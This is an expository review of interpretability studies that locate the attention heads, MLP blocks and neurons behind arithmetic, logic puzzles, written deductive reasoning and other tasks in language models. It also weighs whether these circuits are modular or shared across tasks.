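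The evidence for that is better for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's strongest head restores only 8%, barely more than the next two. Llama's strongest head restores 23% and its second strongest 9%, a larger gap than in Qwen2.5-7B (22% and 13%). The test for separation also covers only the two main directions of variation, so it could miss a signal in others. Still, all six models answer almost perfectly, and a researcher who mapped only the Qwen models would have described a circuit that Gemma and Llama don't clearly have.

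### A logic puzzle and its four families of heads

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave models puzzles with two rules and three facts. One rule might be that A or B implies C, and the other that D implies E. The facts give the truth values of A, B and D, and the question is about C. After a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, such as "A is true".

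Hong and colleagues focused on the first token of that proof, which should be "A". Before writing anything, the model must find the rule that leads to C, check the facts about A and B, and choose between them. Mistral-7B wrote correct proofs for about 70% of these puzzles and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. The researchers built minimal pairs by asking about E instead of C, which changes the correct first token from A to D. They then patched attention-head activations from one run into the other.

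One study of Gemma-2-9B found that 13 of the model's 672 heads matter, and sorted them into four families. It then froze the remaining 659 heads, from the question onwards, at their activations for a second question with a different answer. The resulting model scores 1 if it still prefers the right answer as strongly as the intact model does, and −1 if it prefers the second question's answer just as strongly.

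| Heads left free | What the missing heads do | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit | | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | At the letter in the question, attend to the rule that ends in it | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | Copy the result to the last token | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | Attend to the facts that the rule needs | 0.17 | −0.25 |
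| All but the decision heads | Attend to the letter that should begin the answer | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The circuit works like a chain, and no family of heads can replace another, which is about as modular as reasoning circuits get. But it includes only the heads whose work depends on the question, so it isn't the whole computation. The researchers let the MLP blocks run freely and left everything before the question untouched, and the 13 heads are sufficient only under those conditions.

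Further tests checked what each family does. They rely on the fact that a head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one, and then moves a *value* from wherever it attends. The researchers patched these separately:

- **Rule-locating heads.** They swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and patched in only the keys from the rules. This should make a head that finds rules pick out the wrong one. The damage was greatest for the keys that the rule-locating heads use.
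- **Rule-moving heads.** Changing the question altered the answer through these heads' values, but hardly through their queries or keys. They attend to the same place whatever the question, and only what they carry from there changes.
- **Fact-processing heads.** In Mistral-7B the researchers exchanged the truth values of A and B, so that the answer changed from one to the other. Of all the keys in the facts, only those of one group, which includes two fact-processing heads, had a large effect.
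- **Decision heads.** In the same experiment, patching these heads' keys did little, but patching their queries at the last token did shift the answer. They apparently get the truth values from earlier heads instead of reading them from the facts.

There is more overlap within a family. In Gemma-2-9B, four heads locate the rule, and they repeat nearly the same attention pattern at the two tokens after the letter in the question. In Mistral-7B, the importance of one group of rule-locating heads became clear only when the researchers patched the whole group together instead of one head at a time. One Mistral head belongs to two families. Both models reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they then write out the rule. The sequence of steps is modular, but several heads share some of the steps, and some heads do more than one job.

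Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads in a more parallel arrangement. Some of its fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads and act directly on the output. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Hong and colleagues see this as a difference between larger and smaller models, but they tested the smaller models only on puzzles with "or", which don't require telling the two words apart. They also analysed the 27B model less thoroughly because they lacked computing power.

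The puzzle itself doesn't determine the order of steps, because a very small model solves the same kind of puzzle differently. The researchers trained three-layer transformers only on these puzzles, and one with three heads per layer reached 100% accuracy. When the question concerns the simple rule, this model computes the answer before its third layer, which only passes it on. When the question concerns the rule with "and" or "or", the first two layers build part of the answer and the third completes it. A single direction in the second layer's output determines which of these the third layer does. Subtracting that direction made the model begin its answer as though the question had been about the other rule. In this model, the same layer does different work on different questions, and no set of heads corresponds to a single step of the argument.

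### Reasoning that the model writes out

Models usually solve harder problems by writing out a chain of thought. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the attention heads behind each written step. Their problems have 8 to 18 rules and facts, with letters standing for statements. A model writes down the facts established so far, selects one or two premises, names a rule that applies to them, adds the conclusion, and repeats until it reaches the answer.

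Most of the tokens in such a text are easy to predict. In each step, the models were least confident when picking a premise, when choosing whether to add another, and when naming the rule. For each of these decisions, the researchers changed a fact, a rule or an earlier choice so that a different token became correct, and patched heads between the two versions. Patching a head at the token just before the decision shows whether that head helps make the decision, while patching it at the changed text shows whether it helps read that text.

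Decision-making is concentrated in a few attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 30 of 1,024 heads, about 3%, restored nearly all of the signal for selecting premises and rules, and the same share of heads did so in the other four models. For stopping, they restored 60 to 85%. In Llama, the best single head for selecting a rule restored more than 30%. The sets of heads for different decisions overlap. For example, one head in layer 17 helps select both premises and rules.

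Reading, by contrast, happens in earlier layers, and for most kinds of information, keeping the top reading heads restored much less, while corrupting them also did less harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that reading is "distributed and redundant", with backup heads for the same information. They call this a hypothesis, and their results support "distributed" better than "redundant". If 300 heads each contributed an equal share and none could stand in for another, keeping 30 would still restore a tenth of the signal and removing 30 would lose a tenth. In a redundant arrangement like min(1, A + B), either part alone would restore the whole signal. Showing redundancy would require evidence that other heads take over when the top ones fail.

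The top reading heads also vary more with the wording than the selection heads do. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning steps as ordinary sentences, 80 to 100% of the top 27 selection heads stayed the same. For most reading roles, the overlap was between 40 and 70%. A long list of heads with similar small effects would produce this pattern, since slight changes would reorder the ranking.

Nguyen and colleagues then set the top reading and decision heads for all three decisions to zero, again about 3% of heads. The share of correct steps on their own problems fell to nearly zero in every model, while removing random heads did far less damage. On two existing logic benchmarks, phi-4 dropped to about the level of guessing. It still wrote steps in the right format and copied new conclusions into its list of known facts, but the conclusions were wrong. So laying out an argument and choosing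 its content depend on at least partly different heads. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, more in some models than in others, though part of that drop may be an artifact of setting heads to zero.

An earlier study, *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined how Llama-2 7B reasons in writing about made-up categories. At each step, several attention heads write the answer at the same time, some copying it from the question and others from the steps the model has already written. These routes are fully parallel because they supply the same token, whereas the two main routes for 36 + 59 supply different facts about the sum. Having several routes could make written reasoning quite robust, since every step leaves another copy of the answer in the text for later heads to use. But a head can write the right token and still have little effect on the output,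 so we can't infer from the number of these heads how many the model could lose and still answer correctly.

### How far small puzzles can stand for reasoning

These results come from a narrow range of prompts:

| Study | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model | Sums of two numbers below 100 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations on numbers that are single tokens |
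| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Sums of two numbers below 100 |
| Bhardia and colleagues | Four Qwen models, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B | Which of two numbers is greater |
| Hong and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and 27B | Two rules and three facts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B, phi-4 | 8 to 18 rules and facts, with written steps |
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Made-up categories, with written steps |

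Researchers use templates because patching requires pairs of prompts that match token by token except in one detail, and ordinary questions vary too much for that. Templates also make it possible to collect many examples that should all use the same circuit, but they leave out much of what makes reasoning hard.

These circuit studies leave out problems that the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues searched for their circuit using only prompts that the model got right, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did their patching on such prompts too. The resulting circuits describe successful runs, and a model may use other parts on harder problems. The addition studies also use only numbers and answers that fit in a single token. A model that writes a sum over several tokens must keep track of carries from one to the next, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read numbers digit by digit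 might work differently.

A template also indicates what kind of problem the model has to solve. In the journal citation, nothing shows that the year depends on a sum. The model has to infer that it needs to add, and which numbers to add, before it can use the lookup-table feature. The Anthropic researchers do not establish how it does this.

That example is still good evidence that a part found with bare sums can work elsewhere. The logic heads are weaker evidence of this. Nguyen and colleagues found them using puzzles written with letters, and removing them also ruined performance on puzzles written in English sentences. But those sentences come from templates as well, and use invented words such as "tumpus" and "jompus".

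The Anthropic researchers also traced a question closer to ordinary use, in which they described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one other symptom to ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances. The graph runs from the patient's details to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt, and then to features for other signs of the condition. Features for gallbladder disease were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

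The rival diagnosis was therefore already present in the normal run, and it led to a different question once the first was gone. This resembles a backup, but it produces a different answer instead of restoring the original one. The researchers call this a simple, textbook case. In less tidy medical examples, they found many heuristics working in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

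## Do different kinds of reasoning use different parts?

Addition seems to rely mostly on MLP blocks and logic puzzles mostly on attention heads, but different teams found those circuits, in different models and with different methods. A fair comparison needs one method applied to many tasks in the same model. The studies that do this seem to contradict each other. Different kinds of reasoning use fairly separate sets of neurons but almost the same attention heads and MLP blocks.

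### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues make the strongest case for modularity, using a hypothesis from neuroscience. In the human brain, language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds engage distinct networks of regions. The researchers assembled 46 tasks to match these four networks, then looked for the same division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

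Each task consists of minimal pairs. In an addition task, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. In a physical task, a flashlight shines on rough charcoal or on a steel knife blade, and the question is whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In a social task, Ali praises or shames Wei in front of the class, and the question is how Wei feels. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the model got both versions right.

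They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt, summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The Jaccard overlap between two tasks' sets averaged 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. A clustering algorithm set to form four groups without the domain labels nearly reproduced the domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

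Attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, so the researchers also changed activations directly and measured accuracy. For example, they might run the model on 86 + 15 while giving the top neurons for syllogisms the activations they have on 86 + 16. If addition depends on the same neurons, the model should move towards the wrong answer, 102. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the neurons were chosen for a task in the same domain as the one being tested, and by 2.5 points when they were chosen for a task in a different domain.

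| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make up 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If every domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between its two losses isn't statistically significant.

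The formal domain also combines arithmetic, logic and code. A third of its pairs join two tasks of the same type, and some of those tasks are nearly identical, such as sums written in digits and similar sums written in words. We therefore can't tell from the 14.2% average how much arithmetic shares with logic. The clustering suggests that arithmetic and logic share more with each other than with physical or social reasoning, but they could still be quite separate.

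Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers. This pattern would fit a model that first parses the sentence and then reasons about it.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. The demonstration used only one question, and 5% is fifty times the share of neurons used in the main experiment.

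### Could something else produce the groups?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so the neurons might be responding to the subject matter. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best measure, a model that compares the meanings of whole sentences, produced groups whose agreement score with the four domains was 0.39, half the score for the neurons.

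They also found that two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever of the four similarity measures is used. But the estimated effect of sharing a domain was 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures, so some of the grouping seems to follow what the prompts are about.

A second control used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs and in 3 to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 does worse there because it usually gives the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but hardly separated the three reasoning domains from one another. The researchers conclude that the division depends on being able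 to solve the tasks and doesn't simply come from the prompts or the method. That conclusion is reasonable, but GPT-2 small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. A large model from early in its training, before it could reason, would make a cleaner comparison.

Neither control rules out that the tasks share neurons because their answers are similar. All the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks end in a number, and the researchers scored neurons at the token just before the answer. A neuron that promotes numbers between 150 and 180, like those Nikankin and colleagues found, could help with addition, subtraction and a Python loop without doing any of the reasoning that leads to the number. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of a symbolic task with one in ordinary language. Both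 tasks end in yes or no, so the attention heads they share might help weigh the evidence or only help produce the answer.

### Separate only relative to one another

The 3.0% overlap between domains is small, but it is about sixty times the chance level. In the 24-billion-parameter model, each task's set contains 1,311 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain share roughly 260 neurons, two tasks from different domains share roughly 80, and two random sets of that size would share one or two.

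Uneven use of the network could explain this overlap only if every task drew its top neurons at random from the same 1.7% of the network. More likely, some neurons matter to several domains. But two tasks from the same domain share only about a fifth of their top neurons, so a domain is a loose cluster of circuits rather than a single module that all its tasks use.

The contrast also depends on how many neurons one counts:

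| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The neurons that matter most to a task are fairly specific to its domain, and those further down the ranking are much less so. The first two columns of overlap differ by a factor of 5.4 in the top row but only 1.4 in the bottom row. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but this accounts for only a small part of the 10.2%. The interventions show the same pattern. When the researchers changed the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the effect on other domains was no longer small: accuracy fell by 16.6 points there, compared with 43.0 points within a domain.

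The damage from disabling these neurons depends on what replaces their activations. The main experiment gives each neuron its activation from a prompt with a different answer, which both removes the correct information and adds misleading information. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced performance by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 14.9 within physical reasoning. Replacing the activations with averages reduced it by only 8.0 and 1.8 points. The losses were still larger within a domain than outside it, so this result also supports modularity. But the model can do most of its physical reasoning without those neurons' information, even though activating them wrongly can change its answer.

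### The same blocks for every task

Li and Subramani found much less modularity when they tested whether each circuit recurs across examples of its task and whether it matters more to that task than to others. They examined five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions.

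For each of 1,000 examples $i$ of a task, they took the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. Their measure of consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's parts to zero and recorded how much accuracy fell. The specificity gap for a task is the drop in its accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the others lowered it by 55 on average, the gap would be 5 points.

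They ran everything with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. Relevance patching multiplies the change in activation by a gradient modified to treat some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
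| Specificity gap | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks recur across examples, but they are not specific to one task. Removing the circuit for one task damages a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit does. Neurons are specific to their tasks, but the same ones rarely recur across examples.

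The result for heads and blocks follows partly from the number of parts in the model. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of a tenth of them has 24. Integrated gradients rank nearly all the MLP blocks above the heads, so every task's circuit contains most of the same 26 blocks. Setting nearly all of a model's MLP blocks to zero would ruin its performance on almost any task.

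But the number of parts can't explain everything. The Llama and Qwen models have more parts, and heads make up over half of every circuit found with integrated gradients, yet these models' gaps lie between −0.6 and 2.7 points. Li and Subramani also tested the parts that belong to one task's circuit but not another's. For most tasks, these exclusive parts weren't specific to the task either. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. So at least one kind of reasoning has some parts of its own, even when the model is divided this coarsely.

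The results for Boolean logic are much less informative. Four of the five models got only 57 to 72% of these problems right, where guessing would give 50%, and removing the circuit did little more harm than removing random parts. Comparing addition with logic requires models that can do both.

### Why neurons rarely recur

Low reuse might come from noisy attribution scores, or it might reflect how the model works. Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" account predicts low reuse, because few neurons would matter in half or more of all sums.

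Indirect object identification provides some direct evidence. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features instead of neurons, and found 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit built only from recurring features can therefore miss the ones that produce the answer.

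On average, features were barely better than neurons as units that are both consistent and specific. It was reasonable to hope they would be, since superposition is one explanation for why neurons serve several purposes. Mean reuse rose from 9.4% with neurons to 17.3% with features, mostly because of addition, where it rose from 4% to 41%. Specificity stayed about the same. The large increase for addition is intriguing, but it comes from one small model.

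Reuse can also fall as a model learns. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training, using a stricter rule that counted a head or block as reused only if it appeared in 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. On addition, reuse stayed between 7 and 19% for the rest of the main training run. Perhaps the model first handled every example in the same crude way and later learned to treat them differently. But its accuracy on addition and several other tasks was near chance for most of that time, so the early circuits may be circuits for guessing.

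The choice of method is a bigger problem. Changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 23%, whereas the circuits that integrated gradients found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%. On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and blocks had a correlation of only 0.36. This may be because a task has several valid circuits, but the methods also favour different kinds of parts, and integrated gradients selects more MLP blocks.

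### Can both studies be right?

The two papers mostly agree about single neurons. Li and Subramani find large specificity gaps at that level, and the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlap, except for those of the two sets of science questions. Han and colleagues did not test whole attention heads or MLP blocks, so their results don't contradict the finding that tasks share them. An MLP block in one of their models contains about 30,000 neurons, so two tasks can easily use different neurons in the same block.

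The studies combine examples differently. Han and colleagues add up the scores, which gives the same total to a neuron that contributes 10 units on 2% of the examples and one that contributes 0.2 units on all of them. Requiring a part to appear in half the examples would exclude the first neuron. The sets of neurons in their larger study could therefore vary just as much from one example to the next, because summing would hide the variation. Such a set describes the task as a whole well, but not how the model solves any particular problem.

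Both studies find that larger circuits are less specific. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons they took from each example from 10% to 30%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. In the other study, the domains were harder to distinguish at 5% than at 0.1%.

The interventions also test different things. Setting a whole MLP block to zero removes everything it does, including work that every task needs. As a check, Li and Subramani replaced the block's output with an average, which also removes most of the information about the particular prompt, and their results hardly changed. The substitution used by Han and colleagues changes less, because the two prompts in a pair are nearly identical. A neuron that responds to both in the same way keeps its activation, however essential it is, and gets an attribution score of zero, because the score multiplies by the difference between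 the two activations. Their method therefore finds the neurons that distinguish one answer from another and leaves out those that respond equally to both prompts. Applying the same substitution to whole heads and blocks might reveal more specificity than zeroing them does.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. But neurons are already specific in their 2-billion-parameter models, and the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap does not rise steadily from 24 to 123 billion parameters. It is 3.5 in the 24-billion model, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion models and 4.3 in the 123-billion model.

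### Language against reasoning

If the comparison with the brain holds, language should be the easiest ability to separate from reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* with ten tasks and five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five put language to use, for example to track which object is in which box, name a capital, or continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

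For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. The median Jaccard overlap was 15% between two tasks of form, 11% between two tasks of use, and 11% between one of each. These figures don't show a unified language network. In Llama-3 8B, the circuit for simple arithmetic also had little overlap with the circuit for the task about years, although both tasks involve comparing or combining numbers.

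Every circuit included the MLP blocks in all layers, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". This backbone resembles the shared blocks that Li and Subramani found, but the tasks share more than the backbone. Excluding the connections common to all circuits cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

A different measure, cross-task faithfulness, did separate the two groups. It measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, where 0 is the fully corrupted model's performance and 1 is the intact model's. Its median was 0.11 between tasks of form and 0.14 between tasks of use, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit from one group was tested on a task from the other. These scores are all low, so most circuits perform other tasks poorly. Still, clustering by this measure put the five tasks of form together, and the division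 became clearer when the researchers used finer or coarser parts than connections.

Two circuits can share few connections and still partly substitute for each other if the shared connections are important. Jaccard overlap misses this because it counts every connection equally, and its maximum is lower when the circuits differ in size. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections and the one for naming an object's colour used 3.00%, so their Jaccard overlap could hardly exceed 24%.

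This may explain why Han and colleagues found a clearer language group. They kept only the most influential neurons, the same number for each task, and the domains differ most in those neurons. The two studies also define "neuron" differently. Hanna and colleagues use it for a single number in the vector that a head or block adds to the residual stream, while Han and colleagues use it for a unit inside an MLP block.

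Neuroscientists find the language regions in a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences with its activity when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this procedure, called a localiser, to language models. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text, and found that setting those activations to zero harmed the models' performance on language.

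Hanna and colleagues doubt that this identifies a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, so they are likely to show large differences between almost any two sets of text. Zeroing them can severely harm a model's performance whatever their function. The localisers have also done less well on reasoning, where the same team got mixed results, according to Han and colleagues. A later study by some of the same researchers found sets of neurons that respond to different forms of reasoning, but didn't test whether the sets overlapped or whether the neurons affected the answers. Unlike attribution patching, a localiser doesn't use a gradient to estimate a neuron's effect on the output, so it can select a neuron that responds to stories about people but contributes nothing to the model's judgement about them.

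### Shared functions or general machinery?

Two tasks may share a part because they need the same operation, in which case the model has a reusable module. They may also share it because practically every task needs that part, and then we learn very little about either task from the overlap.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. One was indirect object identification. In the other, the model reads, for example, that there is an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup on the table, and has to give the textbook's colour. The two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the prompt and copy it, so it would make sense for them to use the same heads.

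Li and Subramani object that such overlap isn't enough to show a shared algorithm, since they found it even between addition and science questions. This is a good point, and the 78% overlap would be more informative if compared with the figure for an unrelated task. But most of the overlap they describe comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and only three of those were attention heads. Merullo and colleagues counted heads, so general-purpose MLP blocks can't account for their result. They also intervened on the model, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes these interventions as evidence that the two tasks share computational steps.

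Hanna and colleagues found some support for this in newer models too. The circuits for indirect objects, coloured objects and objects in boxes overlapped by 27% on average, compared with the usual 11%.

The three heads common to all tasks in Llama-3.2-3B show that the two explanations can be hard to separate. At the last token of the prompt, one of these heads gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the problem. Another gives 74% to the body of the prompt, where it attends strongly to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in indirect object identification. Li and Subramani correctly describe this second head as general-purpose, but finding the relevant items is also a specific operation, and a model that uses the same head to do it in every task is reusing a function. The induction heads that continue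 repeated sequences similarly do one simple thing and contribute to many tasks.

If a model builds complex abilities from reusable functions, combining the circuits for two functions might produce a third. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a small transformer with 58 million parameters. They trained it to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, such as copying, reversing or repeating them. For each operation, they learned a mask that kept 13 to 39% of the model's neuron activations and replaced the rest with averages.

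Some circuits could do more than their own task. The circuit for repeating a string, which turns ABC into ABCABC, could also copy a string with 90% accuracy. The copying circuit never repeated a string correctly, although a model could in principle do so by copying it twice. This is consistent with the idea that repeating includes copying and needs something more.

The researchers then combined circuits by keeping every activation that either one contained. The most striking result concerned echo, which writes out the string and then its last symbol again, so that ABC becomes ABCC:

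| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| The two combined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

Neither circuit can echo a string alone, but together they usually can. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of "some degree of modularity". Combining the circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols gave a weaker result. The combined circuit moved the first symbol to the end with 33% accuracy, compared with 0% and 7% for the two circuits alone.

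The combined circuit's new ability is hard to interpret, because the circuit almost entirely lost the ability to reverse a string. Two clean modules should both keep working when combined. The new ability might also come simply from restoring more of the model, which can do all ten operations when intact. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeating circuit would help rule that out.

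The string circuits also show that overlap can be a misleading guide to whether circuits do similar work. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string have some of the highest overlaps, at 36 to 42%, but most of them can hardly do one another's tasks. The circuits for copying and repeating overlap by only 27%, but one can do most of the other's work. Two kinds of reasoning may therefore use the same neurons for different purposes, or depend on the same operation while sharing few neurons.

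## Is there one circuit per task or many?

Comparing the circuits of two tasks assumes that each task has a definite circuit, but repeated searches on a single task can return very different circuits that all work. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that such circuits can be different samples of one computation. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and agree on most of the facts, but they differ on what a working circuit reveals about the model.

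### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues learned masks over the edges of GPT-2 small and tested them on the indirect object task. To test a circuit, they set every edge outside it to zero instead of giving it a value from another prompt. A circuit that passes this test works without input from the rest of the model. They call this kind of standalone circuit a sheaf.

Their search minimises a weighted sum of four penalties. The first penalises wrong answers and the second penalises large circuits. The third favours circuits whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task. The fourth is the new one, and it charges the search for every edge that an earlier circuit already uses. With this penalty, Chen and colleagues found the following pair:

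| Circuit | Edges | Share of all edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 3.56% | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 3.97% | 100% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as correct if "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The two circuits share 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%.

This overlap is about twice the chance level, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. With about 32,500 edges in the model, two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges on average (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500), an overlap of 1.9%, and would almost never share more than 70. The real circuits share 96, even though the search penalised sharing.

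This pair is also an extreme case. In a longer series of searches with the same kind of penalty, the first two circuits overlapped by 12.9%. Two searches that had no penalty and differed only in their random starting values produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

Circuits A and B share most of their nodes but mostly send information between them along different edges. They use 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and their node overlap is 64%, compared with 54% expected by chance. High node overlap alone is weak evidence that two circuits are related, since Li and Subramani found that even the circuits of unrelated tasks contain largely the same MLP blocks. But it does rule out the possibility that A and B are two separate modules.

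The search found similar pairs of circuits on eight other benchmarks. These pairs overlapped by 5 to 11% and got at least 91% of answers right. Most of the benchmarks tested grammar, such as preferring "herself" to "himself" after "Margaret is describing".

### The core that remains

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits had 929 edges on average and together covered 7,382 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. The researchers take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

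I think these numbers support the opposite conclusion. An intersection cannot grow as more circuits are added, and three random circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average. Here the intersection shrank to 11 edges at the sixteenth run and stayed there. Those 11 edges alone solve the task with over 90% accuracy.

An exhaustive search inside this core found a still smaller circuit with just three edges. The first runs from the input to the first MLP block, the second from that block to an attention head called 10.7, and the third from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit gets 86.7% of the answers right. Removing its edges from the otherwise intact model gave these results:

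| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one of these edges does no harm, but removing two usually makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier also cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit above 80%.

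Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the edges is indispensable. They split the task by the order of the names, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and searched again for a circuit for each order, excluding the three edges. They found sparse circuits that worked well for both orders. But splitting the task makes it easier. If the sentences always begin with "Mary and John" and John is always the giver, the answer is always the first name. A circuit can then use the position of the names without detecting which one occurs twice.

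The three-edge circuit probably also takes a shortcut. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" in the intact model and lowers that name's score. The three-edge circuit keeps only the edge into the head's *value* input, the information it moves, and cuts the inputs that determine where it attends. Without those inputs, the head can't distinguish one position from another, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, "John" would then get more of the head's attention, and its score would be lowered more.

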